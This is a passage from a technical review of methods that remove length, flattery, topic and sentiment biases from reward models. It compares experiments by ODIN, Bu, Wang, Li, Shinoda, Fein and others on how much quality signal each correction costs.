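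Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In an example with two spurious features that overlap in the training data, the model gives each a weight of 2/3, but removing one raises the other's weight to 1. With the celebrity photographs, removing hair colour as an input made the network depend more on earrings, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Headings and bullet lists tend to accompany long answers, so a reward model that can no longer use length might rely on them instead.

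### Relearning the lost part from unlabelled data

The remedy that Khani and Liang propose is robust self-training, which uses examples that nobody has labelled:

1. Train a model that may use the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Let it predict labels for a large unlabelled set.
3. Train a second model, without the feature, on both sets.

In the example with one training point, the first model's predictions follow $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. The unlabelled cases vary in $z_2$, so the second model can learn a weight of $\alpha$ for it directly. It then makes the same predictions as the first model without needing $s$. In the linear theory, the predictions match exactly given enough unlabelled data. With the photographs they matched only partly, which was better because the second model regained most of the lost overall accuracy while keeping nearly all of the improvement for people wearing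 only earrings. On toxic comments, the second model gained little.

Self-training is less promising for length bias. In the linear case, the second model reproduces the first model's predictions, including its mistakes. It would again give 1 point for safety warnings, but it would also give 1 point for repetition. If annotators favour padding, the second model learns that preference from the first model's predictions. Self-training helps when a model depends on a separate input that may later be missing or wrong, but a reward model always receives the text it scores.

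### When correlated factors share a component

The third source of damage is how networks store information. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. Researchers had trained autoencoders to make these numbers statistically independent, hoping that each would capture one factor, such as an object's size or colour. This works poorly when the factors are correlated.

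Träuble and colleagues prove that if a model's components are independent and the real factors are not, a model that matches the data perfectly must mix the factors. Their example is foot length and height. If one number represented height and another, independent number represented foot length, the model would predict very tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. The model fits the data better when one number represents overall size and the other represents departures from the usual proportions.

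"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" reports tests of this effect across 4,260 trained models. In one set of computer-drawn scenes, making object size correlate strongly with viewing angle raised the entanglement score for the two factors from 0.08 to 0.38. The rise was much smaller on two other image sets, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Using a hundred labelled images reduced the 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors completely.

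When a network stores two attributes mixed together, removing one can also remove much of the other. Suppose coverage and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and a network stores them as two independent components, their sum and their difference. The sum accounts for 75% of the variance in each. A developer who identifies the sum as the length component and deletes it removes 75% of the variance in coverage, although exact independence from length requires removing only 25%. The edit also leaves some length information behind, because the difference still accounts for 25% of the variance in length.

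The autoencoders were small, and developers do not normally force a reward model's hidden state into independent components. It is an open question whether length and coverage mix in this way inside a reward model. *ODIN* comes closest to forcing this independence, since it trains a quality score and a length score to use different directions of one hidden state.

### What newer erasure studies add

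A network can store unrelated features along the same axis. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that compresses 16 independent features into a hidden state of four numbers. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis. Deleting B's direction raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, a standard method that removes all linear information about a concept while changing the hidden state as little as possible, raised it to 0.044. Reducing the network's output for B without changing the hidden state did not affect A.

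When the directions of A and B overlap only partly, a linear edit can delete one and keep the other intact, but it must stretch some inputs, by a factor of at least 2.3 if the cosine between the directions is 0.9. Samanta and colleagues also let networks learn their own directions for A and B. These directions were opposite in 5% of runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 48% of runs in the setting where they occurred together least.

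A finished reward model outputs a single score, so it has no separate length score to reduce. The projection method of Fein and colleagues removes the average difference between verbose and concise correct answers. Verbose answers to a mathematics question may also show more intermediate steps, in which case removing this difference would also reduce the reward for showing them.

Removing an attribute causes similar damage in full-sized language models. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to stop Llama models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes about jobs, such as plumber, while keeping factual cues, such as the difference between a waiter and a waitress. In Llama 3 8B, one unit of the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 4.0, and one unit of the factual score multiplied them by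 19.0. LEACE cut the stereotype factor to 0.9, close to the value of 1 that means no effect, but it also cut the factual factor to 7.7. Another standard method cut the factual factor to 3.5. Their own projection, which protects the link between the hidden state and a chosen target, kept it at 13.4. In Llama 2 7B, the same projection overshot, raising the factual factor from 15.7 to 24.3.

The choice of projection matters less if developers retrain the last layer afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove that after retraining without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that delete the same directions give the same predictions. A more careful projection can therefore help when someone edits a finished reward model without retraining it, but it cannot restore the information in the deleted directions.

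Image generators show the same pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found that erasing a concept such as "horse" damages related concepts, and that the damage is greater when the concepts are more entangled. By contrast, removing an irrelevant attribute can improve results. When *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about language from numerical representations of Swiss court summaries, searches for the same case in another language improved in every comparison except one that was already perfect.

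Two further studies suggest that much of the damage is avoidable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies so that even nonlinear classifiers had trouble recovering it. It then measured how well the representations still predicted a person's profession. The method kept more useful information when it started from more capable language models, which separate gender and profession better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) improved on this method by training a network to reconstruct the original representation from the erased one plus the gender label. With gender nearly undetectable in representations from the language model BERT, profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for the earlier method. At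 least 13 points of the earlier loss therefore came from the method, not from a real link between gender and profession.

Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation with three hidden factors, only one of which was related to the attribute they erased. That factor faded gradually as the relation grew stronger, though most of it remained at moderate strengths. The two unrelated factors survived almost intact at every strength. If that carries over to reward models, a good eraser could remove length without harming a feature like factual accuracy where the two are unrelated. Completeness would still suffer, because longer answers tend to be more complete.

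## What happened when length was removed from reward models

Most tests of reward models measure the effect of removing length by comparing how often the scores agree with annotators before and after. Agreement fell by less than one point in some tests and by more than six in others, and in a few it rose. Whether a drop means the model lost quality signal depends on what the labels recorded and how the researchers built the test.

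### A small loss made of two larger changes

*ODIN* reported one of the smallest losses in accuracy. Its two-headed reward model started from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

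| Test pairs | Share of pairs | No debiasing | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chose the longer answer | 66% | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Annotators chose the shorter answer | 34% | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| All | 100% | 70.1% | 69.2% |

In a typical 100 pairs, ODIN loses about three agreements where the longer answer won and gains about two where the shorter one did.

The table also implies that much of the length preference survived. The ordinary reward model scores the longer answer higher in about 78% of the test pairs and ODIN does so in about 73%, while the annotators chose the longer answer in only 66%. The correlation between score and length can still be near zero when pooled over many prompts. The small loss in accuracy therefore came from only partly removing the length preference, and is weak evidence of how much full removal would reduce accuracy.

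The researchers then trained language models on the scores, and GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's. To keep length from deciding the outcome, the researchers plotted each model's win score against the average length of its answers. At 210 tokens and above, the best ODIN-trained models scored higher than the best models trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the latter had extra tuning, including length penalties. Below 210 tokens, ODIN had no consistent lead.

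Eight college students also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Each comparison used 60 prompts and two models, one trained with ODIN and the other with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Both models' answers averaged about the same length, near 220, 238 or 265 tokens. The students preferred the ODIN-trained model at all three lengths, and by more at the longer ones. They were asked to value brevity and directness as well as clarity, but this should not have favored either model much, since the average lengths were about the same.

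The equal-length comparison is good evidence that training a language model on ODIN's scores improves its responses at a given length. It doesn't show whether the models should have written longer responses, because holding length equal excludes any benefit of writing more.

### A larger loss on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues found a larger loss when they trained Vicuna-7B reward models on WebGPT. They compared ODIN with an older remedy, balanced data, in which the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length. Their own adaptive method removes the effect of length and then restores some of it, depending on the prompt.

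| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures where annotators chose the longer answer | Failures where they chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

These accuracies are all low. The failure rates imply that annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would do as well as balanced data and slightly better than ODIN. Bu and colleagues give no margins of error. With a test set of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about one point, so the adaptive method's lead over no debiasing could be due to chance. Drops of three and four points are less likely to be.

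The comparison was repeated on two other datasets and with two other base models. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then the correlation between score and length.

| Test | No debiasing | Balanced data | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue | 63.4%, 0.66 | 63.3%, 0.32 | 63.1%, 0.23 | 65.1%, 0.32 |
| Technical questions | 60.7%, 0.36 | 54.2%, −0.05 | 54.4%, 0.10 | 59.1%, 0.20 |
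| Llama-3-8B as base | 64.5%, 0.44 | 61.0%, 0.12 | 60.2%, −0.13 | 63.3%, 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B as base | 63.3%, 0.27 | 57.6%, −0.04 | 58.7%, 0.23 | 62.9%, 0.22 |

The adaptive method beats the other two remedies every time, but it scores lower than no debiasing in three of the four rows. The size of the loss also has little to do with how much a remedy reduced the correlation with length. ODIN cut that correlation by almost two-thirds on dialogue and lost 0.3 points, but with Vicuna-13B it barely changed the correlation and lost 4.6 points. Such a large loss with so little change in the correlation suggests that the training procedure damaged the model in some other way.

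### How much of the loss is a change in tilt

Bu and colleagues interpret the higher failure rate on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer as overcorrection. But part of this pattern arises because they sorted the pairs by which answer won. A rule that always picks the longer answer would fail on none of the pairs where the longer answer won and all of the pairs where the shorter one won. A coin toss would fail on half of each group. Any remedy that weakens a reward model's preference for length therefore raises its failure rate on the first group and lowers it on the second, even if the effect of content on its scores stays the same.

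The sorting does not determine how many extra failures in one group come with each failure avoided in the other. A measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate an observer's acuity from a readiness to say yes, captures this. Let $h$ be how often the reward model favours the longer answer when annotators did too, and $f$ how often it favours the longer answer when annotators chose the shorter one. Then

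$$d=\Phi^{-1}(h)-\Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model simply gives every longer answer a fixed head start, changing the head start moves $h$ and $f$ together and leaves $d$ alone. Damage to its judgment of content lowers $d$. The figures below follow from the failure rates on WebGPT.

| Method | Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | d |
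|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 74% | 0.50 |
| Balanced data | 48% | 0.47 |
| ODIN | 48% | 0.40 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 0.60 |

If the undebiased model kept its $d$ of 0.50 but scored the longer answer higher in only 48% of pairs, its accuracy would fall from 62.2% to about 59.2%. That drop accounts for nearly all of the loss from balanced data and for about 3 of the 4.3 points that ODIN lost. The remaining point or so looks like damage to ODIN's scoring of content, although a difference that small is within the likely error. In ODIN's own test on OpenAssistant, $d$ fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82.

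Most of the lost agreement therefore came from removing the model's preference for longer answers. If the longer answer really is better in 59% of these pairs, a model that favours it in 48% has lost real quality signal. If the true share is near 50%, the drop in agreement is what a successful correction should produce. We can't tell which is true from the test labels, because they carry the same bias as the training labels.

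The adaptive method picks the longer answer about as often as the annotators do. This helps it agree with them, but that rate would be right only if the annotators had no length bias. Its higher $d$ means it also better predicts which longer answers they will choose. It may have learned when readers need detail, or which kinds of prompt make annotators most easily impressed by length.

Bu and colleagues offer some evidence on this from other data. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. Across forum topics such as cooking and legal advice, the adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did. But the human ratings used for comparison may also be biased towards length.

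### The answers that language models wrote

After reinforcement learning, Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each language model with the one trained on undebiased scores, whose answers averaged 261 tokens.

| Reward model used in training | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
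| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The clearest sign of overcorrection came from training the reward model on balanced data. After reinforcement learning, answers were more than a third shorter than the starting model's, although a reward independent of length would give the model no reason to write less. The reward model's scores had a correlation of −0.11 with length, so shorter answers tended to score slightly higher, and reinforcement learning probably magnified this bias.

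ODIN roughly tied with the undebiased model overall while using 55 fewer tokens per answer. It lost 40% to 26% on prompts where annotators had originally chosen the longer answer, and won 30% to 22% on the rest. Sorting the prompts this way doesn't guarantee that difference, because GPT-4o was comparing newly written answers. The difference is therefore stronger evidence than the failure rates that some prompts warrant longer answers. But every percentage within the two groups is an even number, which suggests only 50 prompts in each. At that size the difference could easily be chance, and so could the adaptive method's overall lead.

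Wang and colleagues tested their causal reward model, which matches the distribution of scores across length bins, by training Llama-3 8B on the Alpaca dataset. They report the length results only as plots, in which the conditional and unconditional versions both produced higher win scores against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. This held on a smoothed curve and among the best results at each length. They do not report the reward model's accuracy, so the experiment does not measure how reducing its dependence on length affected accuracy.

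Wang and colleagues also had each reward model rank 50 answers to the same prompt. As the penalty's weight rose, shorter answers moved up the ranking. They interpret this as reduced bias, which is right as long as longer answers still rank higher on average. Once they no longer do, a heavier penalty creates a preference for short answers.

DIR, which limits the information in the hidden states about which answer is longer, also produced shorter answers. On a set of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per answer, against 722 with the adaptive method of Bu and colleagues and 754 for the baseline. Li and colleagues report that the DIR-trained model won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, as judged by another language model.

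### When the judge may favour length too

All these win rates, except the student ratings, come from language-model judges, and some judges favour long answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, published results that allow a check. They applied two length corrections to finished reward models. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for every character. The other fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. They used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, trained language models on those pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own.

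The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how the judge would have decided if the two answers had been equally long. Across the eight combinations of two reward models, two language models and two corrections, the raw win rate fell in seven and the length-controlled rate rose in all eight. In one case, answers became 28% shorter, the raw rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%.

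Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the raw win rates fell because the corrections penalised long answers more than necessary. One of the training sets directly supports this. The reward model chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs before correction, but in only 26% after the per-character penalty, far below an even split. However, the length-controlled win rates moved in the opposite direction from the raw ones, so whether the corrections helped depends on how one treats the judge's preference for longer answers. Relying on the raw rate means treating all of that preference as a response to quality, while relying on the controlled rate means treating all of it as bias. If some longer answers won because they were more complete, the fair figure lies between the two.

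The same problem affects comparisons between debiasing methods. With a language model that had not yet been through RLHF, Li and colleagues found that an open reward model with no added penalty gave a higher raw win rate than DIR, 10.2% against 9.5%. With length control, DIR's win rate was higher, 5.5% against 3.9%, so the choice of reward model depends on which measure is used.

### Pairs that separate style from correctness

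RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, avoids some of these difficulties. It includes each correct and incorrect answer in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted, and pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in every combination of styles. The labels are based on correctness, so an annotator's preference for length does not affect them. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well in all three columns below.

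| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Correct answer has the plainer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, per-character penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, per-character penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
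| DIR, weight 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| DIR, weight 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The GRM and FsfairX figures come from Shinoda and colleagues, and the DIR figures from Li and colleagues.

The fitted curve makes GRM's scores almost independent of style but lowers its accuracy by 1.3 points on pairs with the same style. The same procedure overcorrects FsfairX, which ends up 20 points more accurate when the plainer answer is right. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this reversal because it was 71.3% both before and after. A formula that is about right for one reward model can therefore be far too strong for another.

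The middle column shows whether a correction damaged the judgment of content. It is a weak test of the fitted curve and the per-character penalty, because subtracting a function of length barely changes the score gap between two answers of similar length. DIR changes the hidden states, so its drop of 2.3 points when the weight rises from 1 to 10 is more informative, and it fits the concern that removing length can damage other features too. Li and colleagues also found a significant drop in accuracy at weight 10 on RewardBench, another benchmark.

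At the recommended weight, DIR does little harm but also removes little of the correlation between score and length, which fell only from 0.53 to 0.47 on RM-Bench in the main experiment. Two further experiments compared DIR with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, after another bias had been added to the data. DIR's accuracy was 4.4 and 7.2 points higher where the correct answer was plainer in style, and 0.4 and 1.0 points lower where it was richer. Where both answers had the same style, the differences were −0.4 and +2.1 points.

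The main experiment also gives a reason to be careful with correlations between length and score. In its training data, the chosen answers averaged 623 tokens with the prompt included, against 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training still taught the model to prefer longer answers. They may be right, but RM-Bench mixes chat, mathematics, code and safety questions. If one subject draws longer answers and higher scores than another, length and score will correlate positively even if the model has no preference for length within a subject.

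RM-Bench cannot detect whether a reward model has lost a useful link between length and quality. Each correct and incorrect answer appears in every style, so length carries no information about correctness, and the benchmark favors models that ignore it by design. WebGPT has the opposite problem, since predicting its labels rewards a model for matching any preference for length in them, whether or not that preference is justified.

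RewardBench does not balance style in this way. Shinoda and colleagues split it by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter. When the preferred answer was longer, both corrections lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%. When it was shorter, the per-character penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the fitted curve raised it to 86.0%. Overall accuracy improved by about three points. GRM started with almost no gap between the two groups, and its overall accuracy rose or fell by less than half a point. Removing length seems to help most when a reward model starts with a strong length bias.

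Shinoda and colleagues also propose their own correction, which adjusts a small set of neurons and largely avoids the trade-off between the two groups. But for FsfairX, it does so partly by changing very little. Accuracy moved by about 0.1 points in each group, and when the model labelled training data, it favoured the longer answer in 63% of pairs both before and after the correction.

### Mathematics answers with and without padding

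School mathematics problems have answers that researchers can check. The table shows how often the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' padding test scored a correct answer to such a problem above a wrong one, before and after the researchers projected out length. The wrong answers were close to the natural length of the correct ones.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, after projection | Verbose, after projection |
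|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

All four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, do worse by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer is padded. A padded correct answer might reasonably score lower than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute the problem to the curation, which is plausible, but they did not compare these models with versions trained on uncurated data. The language model that wrote the padding may also have introduced mistakes. The projection recovered much of the loss in three of the models, which supports the view that they had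 learned to penalize length itself.

The DeBERTa row shows that a large drop in accuracy can come from removing bias. Projection cut the model's accuracy on verbose answers by 37 points, from 83.7%. The model had done no better than chance at natural length, so the lost accuracy was almost entirely length bias, even though the labels in this test are objectively correct. In a test set where the correct answers happened to be long, the same drop would look like a serious loss of quality. A test therefore needs to vary length separately from correctness, in addition to having checkable labels.

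The correlation between a reward model's scores and length can be misleading about the direction of its length bias. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores had a positive rank correlation with length of 0.37, although it penalized padding more than any other model in the mathematics test. After the projection reduced this penalty, the correlation rose to 0.44. A developer who saw only the 0.37 correlation might have added a length penalty and made the model's bias against padding worse.

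Removing the length direction did not seem to make the reward models worse at choosing answers to mathematics problems. Each model picked the best of 64 generated answers to each problem. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

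A cruder correction gave less reassuring results in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward that subtracted 0.001 points per unit of length, then tested it on tasks with answer keys. Its accuracy was 76.0% on school mathematics, against 83.9% for the baseline, and 60.4% on programming problems, against 70.1%. Because these tasks have checkable answers, an annotator's or judge's preference for length can't explain the drops. The language model probably wrote out fewer steps and made more mistakes. The penalty did not harm every skill or model, however. Reading comprehension improved from 66.5% to 78.9%, and with a different starting model the penalty slightly raised the average over nine tasks.

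DIR had the highest average on those nine tasks, 66.2% against 62.8% for the baseline. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The average is therefore weak evidence that removing length improved the language model's general abilities.

### Which studies can tell lost quality from removed bias

A convincing test would use labels from tasks with checkable answers, edit answers to vary their length independently of correctness, and have people or models compare outputs of equal length. Each of these covers a weakness in the others. The studies are compared below on all three.

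| Study | Checkable labels | Edited answers | Comparison at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Only for general skills after training | No | Yes, with human raters |
| Bu and colleagues | No | Yes, but judged against human ratings | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Partly, by plotting win scores against length |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through RM-Bench | Yes, by statistical adjustment |
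| Shinoda and colleagues | Yes, through RM-Bench | Yes, through RM-Bench | Yes, by statistical adjustment |
| Fein and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, by statistical adjustment |

Bu and colleagues make the most direct claim that removing length destroys useful signal, but their evidence is among the weakest. It consists of annotator labels, groups sorted by the outcome and a small test with a single judge. Their explanation may still be right. The students' ratings in *ODIN* are more trustworthy, but they measure only quality at a fixed length. Wang and colleagues do not measure any loss of quality signal from their penalty.

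Fein and colleagues show most clearly that a reward model can come to penalize length, though their models were trained on curated data, not with an independence penalty. Li and colleagues come closest to testing such a penalty properly, but the weight they recommend leaves most of the correlation between length and reward in place. Their test, like that of Shinoda and colleagues, also uses edited answers in which length is irrelevant to correctness.

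None of the six studies includes the most direct test of overcorrection. Researchers would train the same reward model at several penalty weights, then have each version score pairs in which a complete answer competes with a shortened one that omits something the reader needs. In mathematics and programming, they could check that the omission makes the answer wrong. If accuracy on those pairs fell as the weight rose, while accuracy on padded pairs improved, the penalty would be removing quality along with bias. *Judging the Judges* used both kinds of pairs to test language models as judges, so such pairs are not hard to make.

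## What happened when topic, sentiment and flattery were removed

The length experiments are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the link between length and quality is real. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an attribute in the training data. A reward model that stops using the planted attribute should lose no quality signal, so any drop in accuracy on clean data must come from the method.

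### A planted phrase of agreement

Wang and colleagues tested their causal reward model on flattery, using questions in which the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. Scoring answers only by whether they contained this phrase would therefore rank 80% of the pairs correctly. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

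| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 answers flattered |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

This order fits the way they built the data. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A perfectly accurate score based only on content will therefore average higher on answers with the phrase. The unconditional penalty counts this gap against the score, while the conditional penalty does not. By the base-rate bound, if a verdict were fully independent of the phrase, its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 0.60.

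The fall from 92.7% to 19.8% may exaggerate the change in behaviour, because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase. If every answer had the same chance $p$ of containing it, the reported figure would be $p^{50}$. A result of 19.8% would then mean that 97% of answers still contained the phrase, down from 99.8%. If the model always used the phrase on some prompts and never on others, the share of answers containing it could be as low as 20%.

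The user's suggestion is also correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right." is always true. The test therefore doesn't measure real flattery, which means agreeing with people who are wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the rest of each answer was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether quality fell.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after adding the same phrase to answers in a set of human comparisons. They varied how many pairs contained the phrase and how often it was in the chosen answer. They then tested each reward model on clean answers, and again with the phrase added to the rejected answers. In the most heavily contaminated data, the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs and was in the chosen answer 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on this data was 86.4% accurate on clean answers and 79.7% accurate when the phrase was added to the rejected ones.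 With DIR, their penalty on information in the hidden states, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

Removing the phrase did not lower accuracy on clean answers, which averaged 87.9% with DIR and 85.4% without it over nine settings. Removing bias explains only part of that gain. In three of the settings, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected answers, so there was no bias to remove, yet DIR still raised average accuracy by 1.7 points. InfoRM, an older method that compresses the hidden state without using information about the phrase, averaged 87.7%. Both methods probably help by limiting overfitting in general, which could hide a small loss from removing the phrase.

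### Concepts in reviews

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove subject matter. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon, with labels for concepts such as food, music or size. The labels came from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), who had picked concepts whose mention should not affect whether a review is positive. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a review. The chosen answer was the correct word, "positive" or "negative", and the rejected answer was the other word.

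They measured the accuracy of the language model after reinforcement learning, along with a bias score that Zhou and colleagues had devised. If $A$ is accuracy on a group of reviews, the score is

$$\big[A(\text{positive, concept})-A(\text{positive, no concept})\big]-\big[A(\text{negative, concept})-A(\text{negative, no concept})\big]$$

The bias is above zero if mentioning the concept pushes the model towards "positive" and below zero if it pushes towards "negative". The table averages the bias over three concepts per dataset and ignores its sign.

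| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Unconditional | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| Amazon | None | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Unconditional | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Conditional | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |
| IMDB | None | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
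| IMDB | Unconditional | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty gave the best accuracy and the least bias on Yelp and Amazon. On IMDB it also left the least bias, but it lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while the unconditional penalty raised accuracy by about 14. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two penalties and leave the explanation to future work.

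### Why accuracy fell on the film reviews

The evidence doesn't support the explanation that music, acting and comedy really affect how people feel about a film and that the conditional penalty removed this useful signal.

The concept is in the prompt, so both answers to a review share it. If a reward model scores every correct word 1 and every wrong word 0, reviews that mention music have the same mix of scores as reviews that don't, and the chosen answers score 1 in both groups. A perfect classifier therefore satisfies both penalties, so neither has to reduce accuracy.

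Other results suggest that concept bias can be reduced on IMDB without lowering accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added reviews to the training data of DistilBERT, a small language model, so that each concept occurred equally often in positive and negative reviews. A chatbot wrote the new reviews by inserting the concept into existing ones. Average bias on the three film concepts fell from 6.1 to 2.1, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points on reviews without the concept and by 1.9 points on reviews with it.

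Llama 3 8B's 74% accuracy without a penalty is also suspiciously low. When Zhou and colleagues earlier fine-tuned the older Llama 2 7B on concept-biased IMDB reviews, it scored between 95% and 98%, and even DistilBERT scored 89% to 91%. They built their biased data slightly differently, by dropping the negative reviews that mentioned the concept, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. Something in the reward modelling or the reinforcement learning probably damaged the model before any penalty was applied, in which case the 88% reached with the unconditional penalty is a partial recovery.

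Penalty strength is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues used a conditional weight of 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets. Their unconditional weight was also highest on IMDB, at 3, and accuracy rose there, but the two penalties have different scales. The conditional version also splits each batch of 64 pairs into smaller groups, which makes its estimates noisier.

The failure may come from a single training run. The IMDB percentages for music, acting and comedy are consistent with one model's answers to one set of 560 reviews, sorted in three different ways. If that is how they were produced, the model trained with the conditional penalty got 57% of the reviews right. Wang and colleagues mention no repeat runs for this experiment, so they cannot rule out that the result was bad luck.

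A model can also get a low bias score without classifying reviews well. One that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 100% on positive reviews and 0% on negative ones, whatever they mention, so its bias score is zero. Some of the apparent reduction in bias on IMDB may therefore come from the model getting worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

### The 2021 experiments on text classifiers

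Before anyone used these penalties on reward models, Veitch and colleagues tested their theory by training BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify text.

The first experiment planted an attribute in Amazon clothing reviews by adding either "xxxxx" or "yyyyy", chosen at random for each review, to the end of common words such as "the". Reviews were then selected so that 70% of those with one ending had high star ratings, compared with 30% of those with the other. Reviewers choose a rating and write to match it, so under the theory, the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the endings changed the predicted rating for 1.4% of reviews under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one.

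A strong enough unconditional penalty also made predictions stable, but only at very low accuracy. The base-rate bound explains why. If predictions are independent of the ending, and the shares are 70% and 30%, the error rates for the two endings must add up to at least 0.40. The endings are equally common, so at least 20% of all predictions must be wrong, even though the endings have nothing to do with the review.

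The next experiments used natural text and treated sentiment as the nuisance attribute, with star rating as a proxy. One classifier predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the unconditional penalty is appropriate under the theory. Veitch and colleagues created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by setting separate vote thresholds for labeling positive and negative reviews "helpful". Another classifier predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing". The product determines what people write about it, so here the conditional penalty is appropriate.

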